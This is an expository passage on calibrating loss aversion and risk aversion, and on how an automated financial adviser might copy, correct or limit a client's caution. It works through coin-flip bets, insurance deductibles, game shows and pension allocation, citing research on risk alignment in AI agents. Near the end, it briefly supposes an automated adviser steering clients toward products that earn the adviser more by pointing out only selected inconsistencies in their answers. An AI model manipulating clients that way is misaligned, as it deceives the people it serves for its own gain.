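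Oprea gave 113 of his own undergraduates more training and five times the usual incentives, and their loss aversion was 54 percent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. He warns that mistakes with mirrors don't directly measure mistakes with lotteries, and adding risk might itself make a problem harder. We therefore can't assume that 54 percent of measured loss aversion is error, which would turn a measured λ of 2 into a true λ of 1.46.

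Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless choices can show these patterns but rejects the inference. He argues that complexity helps to explain loss aversion but cannot replace it. He points out that Kahneman and Tversky, who introduced prospect theory in 1979, derived it from general principles of perception and already expected the behaviour it describes to include choices people could not justify. On this view, λ can predict a client's choices very well without accurately describing what the client wants. A learner that uses λ for both purposes needs a further assumption about the client's values.

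The adviser could test that assumption with a mirror. For the $100/$110 flip, the mirror pays the average of 100 boxes, 50 with a gain of $110 and 50 with a loss of $100, which is a certain $5. If the client refuses this too, the learner should record a tendency to make mistakes with offers in this format and treat the refused flip as poor evidence about λ. If the client accepts the mirror but refuses the flip, the risk or the loss itself is a more likely reason for the refusal.

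### One gamble at a time

Estimates of loss aversion depend on an assumption about framing. Zhang points out that laboratory evidence on losses makes sense only if participants ignore the money they have gained elsewhere. Someone who counted the month's pay would rarely consider themselves worse off after losing $10 in an experiment.

People seem either to ignore the rest of their finances or to take them into account, with few in between. In experiments by Ellis and Freeman, which Zhang cites, most participants either considered each choice separately or considered their choices together. Only about 5 percent were best described as partly combining them. Ellis and Freeman suggest that people who treat choices separately may not know how to combine them, may not realise that combining them can pay noticeably better, or may just be keeping the decision simple.

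Offering a client many flips at once can show which explanation fits them. One hundred independent flips, each losing $100 or winning $110, gain $500 on average and have a 31 percent chance of losing money overall. A client with CARA utility who is indifferent to one flip is also indifferent to the hundred. A client with straight-line values who sees the hundred flips as a single gamble compares the average gain with λ times the average loss, and accepts unless λ is above 3.3. The average gain is about $716 when overall losses are counted as zero, and the average loss is about $216 when overall gains are counted as zero.

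Anyone with the mean λ of 1.955 would therefore refuse each flip on its own but accept the flips as a package. The learner should store such a client's λ and also record that the client usually applies it to each gamble separately.

### When the stakes are higher

Insurance records provide evidence from people spending their own money. In the best-known example, Sydnor's 2010 study of deductibles, the homeowners described earlier paid about $100 a year to cut their deductible by $500, though the extra cover was worth only about $25. Curved utility can explain this choice only if α is at least 0.002 per dollar, more than twice the value fitted to the coin flip.

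Loss aversion doesn't easily explain the price either, even for a homeowner who expects to buy the extra cover. For that homeowner, going without it means a 95 percent chance of saving $100 and a 5 percent chance of losing a further $400. With the mean λ from Brown and colleagues, the cover is worth about $47. A price of $100 requires a λ of 4.75, and a person with that λ would risk $100 on a coin flip only if they could win at least $475.

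A simpler possibility is that homeowners act as if the chance of a claim were about 20 percent, since a fifth of $500 is $100. They might give small probabilities too much weight, as many of Oprea's participants did even when no risk was involved. They might also overestimate how often houses flood, or choose the deductible their agent recommended. An adviser that learned λ from insurance policies would mistake any of these for a strong dislike of losing money.

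Game show stakes come closer to the size of a pension. In *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2012) analysed players' decisions in a show with prizes above half a million dollars. Players were practically risk neutral when the stakes were small and risk averse when they were large, as expected utility theory requires. A γ of about 1 described the average player.

The table compares the curvature implied by these choices. The first two rows assume that curvature is the only cause of the choices and that the person has $300,000.

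| Choice | Money at stake | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to risk 10 to gain 11 on a coin flip | About 10 | At least 2,725 |
| Paying $100 to lower a deductible by $500 | $500 | At least 610 |
| Decisions in the game show | Up to more than $500,000 | About 1 |

Someone who applies to appear on a game show may enjoy risk more than a typical homeowner, but it is hard to believe that they differ by a factor of 2,000 in how quickly money loses its value to them. As in the earlier arithmetic about a single imaginary client, larger stakes led to smaller estimates in these real decisions.

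The contestants were nearly risk-neutral at small stakes, whereas 88 percent of the Rotterdam students turned down a favourable bet. One likely reason for the difference is that contestants never risk their own savings. If they count only the money they brought with them, every prize is a gain, so loss aversion doesn't affect their choices. This explanation depends on the reference point, because a contestant who has come to expect a large prize might see a smaller one as a loss.

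Bombardini and Trebbi found that other theories fitted the data as well as expected utility did for lotteries with substantial stakes, so the choice of theory matters less for large decisions. A γ of around 1 is a reasonable first guess for a client's pension, and the learner can revise it as the client makes or describes other large decisions. Refusals of small bets should have little influence on the estimate, because they may reflect loss aversion, an imprecise sense of the amounts or a misunderstood question.

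It is uncertain whether a person who refuses small bets keeps refusing them as they get richer. Among the Georgia State students described earlier, caution faded once the sure amount had risen by a little over $100. But when Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues tested 41 German students with sure amounts from €3,000 to €110,000, most refused even-chance bets with gains 10% larger than the losses. The students had only a small chance of playing for real, through an arrangement with a casino, and Harrison and colleagues object that this made the added wealth extremely risky and perhaps close to hypothetical. But Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues also tested 30 students in India, who mostly refused bets with gains one and a half times as large as the losses while the sure amount rose from two days' pay to 120 days' pay. Harrison and colleagues expect the answer to differ between populations, which seems right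 on this evidence. A learner can allow for that by recording, with every refusal, how much money the client had and what sure amount was on offer.

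## Copying, correcting or limiting a user's caution

Even if an adviser knows which small bets its client refused and how much money the client had each time, it must still decide how much those refusals should count when it acts for the client. It can copy the client's caution, refusing whatever the client would refuse. It can correct the caution by estimating how much of it is error and removing that part. Or it can limit where the caution applies, using caution about $100 to guide decisions about $100 but looking for other evidence before deciding about $100,000.

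### Copying the client

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) contrasts two designs for an AI that acts on someone's behalf. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk. With off-the-shelf tools, developers set each tool's attitude to risk and users choose among several tools, much as employees choose among a few funds in a workplace pension. Developers can also mix the two designs, for example by letting an agent copy its user except where they consider the user reckless.

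Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose financial adviser makes an extremely risky bet with the client's retirement savings. The bet pays off and leaves the client with slightly more money than a safe investment would have earned. The client has lost nothing if caution is only a strategy for getting money. But some people value safety for its own sake, or feel alienated when someone takes risks in their name that they would never take themselves. The adviser has deprived such a client of something even though the bet succeeded. This is the best argument for copying a user's caution, and it is even stronger for an assistant that writes emails or arranges meetings, because other people will treat the assistant's actions as the user's own.

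Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that developers can faithfully copy a user's caution from choices between lotteries. They cite experiments by Holt and Laury in which people were about equally cautious with small and large payoffs when the money was hypothetical, but more cautious with large payoffs when it was real. Different methods of measuring risk aversion also give different answers about which of two people is more cautious, so the problem isn't limited to the size of the payoffs.

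Asking people how willing they are to take risks in general is cruder but seems to work better. Dohmen and colleagues put this question to about 22,000 Germans in a survey and found that the answers predicted how people behaved in experiments with real payoffs. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest asking users for a number from 0 to 10 and using it to place each of them in one of five broad classes. In their example, a travel agent gets users who answer 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, those who answer 4 to 6 three hours before, and those who answer 9 or 10 one hour before. The agent can then adjust to what the user does, but it doesn't apply what it learns about flights to the user's investments.

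Suppose the person with $300,000 answers 3 and the adviser assigns them the conservative portfolio from a table by the broker Charles Schwab that Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce. That portfolio holds 30 percent in shares, or $90,000, where the CARA learner would hold $1,650. The classes avoid the calibration problem because experts decide what suits each class in each kind of decision, rather than extending a curve from a coin flip to a pension. The client's pension therefore depends heavily on the experts' judgement. Kimball (2020), in *Dan Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball*, points out that advisers usually measure where a client ranks in the population, while economic theory requires the actual value of the client's risk parameters. An adviser who knows only that a client is more cautious than most people can't tell whether to hold 30 or 60 percent in shares. On Schwab's figures,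 $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio and $676,000 in the moderate one.

Questionnaires are also easy to distort. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, surveyed more than 3,000 experienced American investors and reversed the order of the answer options for half of them. One question asked how large a fall in a $100,000 investment they could tolerate over a year. Of the respondents who saw the largest fall, 40 percent, at the bottom of the list, 28 percent chose it, compared with 39 percent of those who saw it at the top.

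Yan and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 7,141 users of a Chinese automated adviser. Putting the riskiest answers first raised the share of users in the most risk-tolerant of five categories from 48 to 57 percent. Among people who bought automated products, those who saw the riskiest answers first put an average of 3,280 yuan more into the aggressive strategy. But users who saw that version were also 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy any automated product, perhaps because some found the recommendations too risky. The trial is strong evidence that a trivial feature of a form can change real investments. It also weakens the case for broad classes, since a client near a boundary may be placed on either side of it depending on the order of the answers.

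### One refusal or a hundred

A system that perfectly copies a client's caution can still serve the client badly if it handles decisions one at a time. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering some lunch companions a coin flip to lose $100 or win $200. One colleague declined, saying "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but offered to play if Samuelson would promise a hundred such bets.

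Together, the hundred bets gain $5,000 on average. The colleague loses money overall only if 33 or fewer of them win, and the chance of that is about 1 in 2,300. An assistant that met the same bets one by one over a year, and copied the colleague's refusal each time, would give up that almost certain profit, even though the colleague would have accepted all hundred bets as a package.

Samuelson thought the colleague's mistake was to accept the hundred flips. He proved that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse a bet at every level of wealth within some range must also refuse any series of such bets that stays within that range. The proof works backwards from the last flip. After 99 flips, whatever the results, the colleague would rather skip the last one, so a contract for 100 flips is worse than a contract for 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.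 Samuelson added that the colleague should have divided the risk instead of multiplying it, by asking for a hundred flips that each lost $1 or won $2. These have the same 1 in 2,300 chance of an overall loss, but the most the colleague could lose is $100 instead of $10,000.

The theorem is correct, but Rabin's later result makes its premise hard to accept. Someone with logarithmic utility would refuse the $100/$200 flip only if they owned less than $200. Under CARA, someone would refuse it only if their α were at least 0.0048, and they would then also refuse to risk $145 on a coin flip for any prize. In a footnote, Samuelson considered a kink in a man's utility function at his present wealth, but dismissed it as a quibble because giving the man a dollar would move him off the kink. A kink that moves with the person's wealth fits the colleague's explanation much better. As with the hundred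 $100/$110 flips discussed earlier, loss aversion can explain both of the colleague's answers. With straight-line values, he refuses one flip but accepts the package if λ is between 2 and about 33,000.

Copying a user's caution therefore gives up the most when an assistant makes many small, independent decisions with good odds. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect automation to create more of these decisions, and give the example of a hundred flips that each lose $750 or win $1,000. Each flip gains $125 on average (their paper puts it at $250), and the hundred together have about a 7 percent chance of an overall loss. When the odds are less favourable, it takes many more flips to make a loss this unlikely. A thousand of the $100/$110 flips from the running example gain $5,000 in total on average, with about the same chance of an overall loss.

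### Whose hundred bets?

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) applies Samuelson's puzzle to machines that make decisions for many people. In one example, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody, an average of 1.5. Thoma thinks many people would still choose the first, and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral.

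Suppose a designer has to set one rule for a hundred such emergencies. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average. Each risky choice saves either one fewer person or two more than the safe choice, so the odds are the same as in Samuelson's bet, with one life in place of $100. The chance that the risky rule saves fewer people than the safe rule is again about 1 in 2,300. Thoma argues that, from the designer's position, insisting on the safe rule would be unreasonably cautious.

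In a second example, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3 percent chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1 percent chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers might stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. But over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, and changing lanes kills 200.

Thoma concludes that designers have to decide for whom a machine is acting. If it acts for the individual user, it should sometimes be risk averse, and perhaps the user should be able to adjust how much. If it acts for the company or regulator that controls thousands of machines, it should be risk neutral in each decision. Acting for the user means more deaths overall. Acting for the company or regulator gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make, and leaves users living with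 decisions they would not have endorsed.

The argument transfers only partly to a financial adviser. A client who takes a hundred small bets receives their total, so it is in the client's interest to judge them together. But suppose a company advises a million clients, and each is offered a separate coin flip that loses $100,000 or gains $110,000. If they all accept, the company can be practically certain that its clients will gain about $5,000 each on average, but about half a million of them will lose $100,000. A client with $300,000 doesn't share in the other clients' winnings and should judge the flip on its own.

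Samuelson made a similar point about insurance when he distinguished adding risks from sharing them. Thoma's calculation also requires the risks to be independent, but a market crash hits all the clients' pensions in the same year. The aggregate view is therefore a good reason to override a client's caution about repeated small bets, but not about their pension.

### Correcting the answers

In the abstract of *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, a Global Priorities Institute seminar talk, Thoma notes that the conflict between people's attitudes to small and large gambles is irrational under expected utility theory, but that the theory doesn't determine which attitude should change. A system that corrects its client's answers needs some way to decide which attitude to change.

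One approach uses a model of how people make choices. Decision analysts traditionally ask a client about gambles, work out a utility function from the answers and recommend whatever maximises expected utility. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, accept the last step but object to how analysts interpret the answers. People's answers violate expected utility theory, so the inferred utilities are biased. As a result, two standard methods systematically disagree. One asks for a sure sum as good as a given gamble, and the other asks for a probability that makes a gamble as good as a given sum.

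Bleichrodt and colleagues use prospect theory to remove the effects of loss aversion and probability weighting from the answers, then use the corrected utilities in ordinary expected utility calculations. In their experiment, the correction eliminated the disagreement between the two methods. They recommend it when an analyst can't resolve the biases by talking with the client, which is usually the case for an app.

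To see what such a correction does, suppose the adviser asks the person with $300,000 about a gamble that would leave them with either $600,000 or $150,000. What chance of the better outcome would make the gamble as good as staying put? The client says two thirds. Give $150,000 a utility of 0 and $600,000 a utility of 1, and write U for the utility of $300,000. Expected utility theory then makes U equal to 2/3, which corresponds to a γ of 2. But if the client sees $150,000 as a loss and weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains, indifference means

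p·(1 − U) = λ·(1 − p)·U, so U = p / (p + λ·(1 − p))

When p is 2/3 and λ is 2, U falls to 1/2 and γ falls to 1. This leaves out probability weighting, which would need a further adjustment. The table uses the same share returns as before and shows how much the results depend on λ.

| λ used in the correction | Corrected γ | Pension in shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 2 | 75% |
| 1.2 | 1.74 | 86% |
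| 1.955, the mean that Brown and colleagues found | 1.03 | 100% |

A correction based on the average person could therefore be as inappropriate as no correction. If this client's own λ is 1.2, using the mean of 1.955 would treat much of their real aversion to large losses as a bias. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that the corrected utilities depend less on how the analyst phrased the question, but it doesn't show that the client would want the adviser to ignore losses.

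Another approach is to let the client make the correction. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) call people's initial answers untutored because they may contain mistakes. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, including questions that differed only in presentation. According to expected utility theory, a person should answer such questions the same way. When a student didn't, Benjamin and colleagues pointed out the inconsistency and let the student revise either answer.

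On average, the revised choices were more consistent with almost all of the theory's axioms, and the exception involved a purely hypothetical reference point. This is some evidence that people see many of their inconsistencies as mistakes once they notice them. But pointing out an inconsistency may itself pressure people to remove it, and students answering questions about a distant retirement have little reason to resist. The method also assumes that reasoned choices are a better guide to preferences than initial ones, which Benjamin describes as the key assumption.

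An assistant could use this procedure with Samuelson's colleague by showing him that he refused one flip but accepted a hundred. The colleague might decide to accept single flips as well, or agree with Samuelson and turn down the hundred. He might also keep both answers because he dislikes the moment of losing $100, which he would experience once per flip if he played them separately, whereas he would see only a final total if he played a hundred together. A correction based strictly on expected utility would treat keeping both answers as an error.

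The main objection to correcting a client's caution is that it may express something the client cares about. If it does, an adviser who removes it from the utility function will accept bets the client had good reason to refuse. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that many welfare economists prefer to judge people's welfare by the preferences their behaviour reveals, largely because they worry about paternalism.

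Yan and colleagues warn that an automated adviser could profit by steering clients towards unsuitable products while the choices still appear to reflect the clients' own preferences. An adviser that earns more from shares than from bonds could similarly abuse a correction procedure by pointing out only the inconsistencies that make clients seem too cautious.

Correcting a client's caution is easiest to defend when the client has seen the specific inconsistency and agreed to the change. Using a formula to remove loss aversion without asking the client is much harder to justify, although it may be better than treating the raw answers as if they reflected only the curvature of the client's utility function.

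### Limiting how far the caution reaches

An adviser doesn't have to decide whether a client's refusal of a small gamble was a mistake if it can avoid using that refusal in decisions where the answer would matter. It can follow the client's caution at the stakes where the client showed it, estimate attitudes to larger sums from other evidence, and ask the client when that evidence is insufficient. To do this, it needs questions at several stake sizes, separate estimates of the kink and the curvature in the client's utility function, more than one model of the client, and a rule for when to ask.

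The table lists five models that fit the answer of the person with $300,000 who needs a prize of $110 to risk $100. One explains the answer by curvature alone. The other four use a λ of 1.1, with either no curvature or a γ of 1, 2 or 7, which covers most of the range of estimates that Kőszegi and Rabin collected. The first five rows give the prize needed on a coin flip under each model.

| Decision | Curvature only, γ = 272 | Kink only | Kink, γ = 1 | Kink, γ = 2 | Kink, γ = 7 |
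|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk $100 | $110 | $110 | $110 | $110 | $110 |
| Risk $1,000 | No prize is enough | $1,100 | $1,104 | $1,108 | $1,128 |
| Risk $10,000 | No prize is enough | $11,000 | $11,400 | $11,830 | $14,600 |
| Risk $50,000 | No prize is enough | $55,000 | $66,600 | $84,600 | No prize is enough |
| Risk $100,000 | No prize is enough | $110,000 | $168,600 | $366,700 | No prize is enough |
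| Highest premium against a 1% chance of losing $50,000 | $45,700 | $500 | $546 | $599 | $982 |
| Pension in shares | $1,650 | All | All | About two thirds | About a fifth |

The adviser starts by asking what prize would make the client risk $1,000. An answer near $1,100 rules out the model with curvature alone, which predicts that the client would refuse even a billion dollars. This question prevents the worst of the calibration problem, but it can't distinguish between the other four models, because their predictions differ by only $28 and few people know their own preferences that precisely.

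The adviser can make some decisions without asking more questions to find out which model is right. Under all four remaining models, the user should decline insurance against the 1 percent chance of losing $50,000 if it costs $1,200 and buy it if it costs $450. The pension is different, because the recommended amount in shares ranges from a fifth of the pension to all of it, depending on the model.

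To decide whether another question is worth the client's time, the adviser can put a price on the disagreement. Leaving the kink aside, a share f of the pension invested in shares is worth about

300,000·[0.06·f − ½·γ·(0.2·f)²]

dollars a year more to the client than bonds. If γ is really 1 and the adviser holds only a fifth in shares, the client loses the equivalent of about $8,600 a year. If γ is really 7 and the adviser puts everything in shares, the loss is about $25,900 a year. Either figure easily justifies a few minutes of questions.

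The adviser asks about $10,000 and then about $50,000. Suppose the client wants about $11,500 to risk $10,000, which makes a γ of 7 unlikely. For the $50,000 question, the adviser shows a list of possible prizes with the smallest at the top, then some days later shows it with the largest at the top. The client picks $70,000 the first time and $80,000 the second. One list alone would have given a precise but misleading answer. With a λ of 1.1, the two answers correspond to γ values of about 1.2 and 1.8, and the adviser should keep both.

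With these values, between three quarters and all of the pension would go into shares, depending also on whether the client is as loss-averse about a yearly pension statement as about a coin flip. The disagreement is now much narrower, and the adviser can ask directly whether to move the last quarter, $75,000, from bonds to shares. Doing so would add $4,500 in an average year, but in the worst year out of twenty it would leave the client at least $20,000 worse off than bonds would. The client can answer this question without thinking about coin flips. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend questions like this, which resemble the decision the system has to make.

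If the client doesn't reply, the adviser needs a default. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that someone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. In her example, a driver needs permission to take passengers in a car with broken seat belts, but not to repair the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle counts exposure to losses as a harm but ignores the harm of missing out on gains.

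For a pension, the adviser can compare the two harms instead of assuming that one is worse. In the earlier calculation, being far too bold cost the client three times as much as being far too cautious, which favours caution. Holt and Laury's experiments also favour caution, because people underestimated how cautious they would be with large real payoffs. Three quarters in shares, or $225,000, is a sensible default for this client. "Within reason" has to exclude the curvature-only model, or the default would bring back the $1,650.

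Small bets need a different kind of limit. If someone offers the client a single coin flip to lose $100 or win $110, the adviser should decline, since the client would decline and doing so gives up only $5 in expected value. For a stream of small decisions, such as whether to buy extended warranties or refundable tickets, the adviser can ask once whether the client wants to judge each one separately or all of them by their yearly total. Samuelson's colleague, who refused one bet but would have accepted 100, in effect chose the total. A cap on total losses, such as $1,000 a year, would address Samuelson's concern that a long series of bets increases the most a person can lose.

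The procedure requires more of the client than copying does, and it relies most on answers about hypothetical sums. Its models might also all be wrong in the same way. The four left after the $1,000 question share a single λ, so none of them describes a client who weighs losses heavily at $100 but hardly at all at $50,000. An adviser could add such a model, but the results on identifiability imply that it can't add every curve that fits.

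A client may also have no settled attitude to risk. Yan and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that risk aversion is not fully determinate, because the estimates change with irrelevant features such as the order of the answers. If the client's two answers about $50,000 had been $60,000 and $150,000, further questions might only have produced more conflicting answers. The adviser could then show the client what each portfolio would have earned and lost in past decades and let the client choose, as Clatterbuck and colleagues propose for their off-the-shelf tools.
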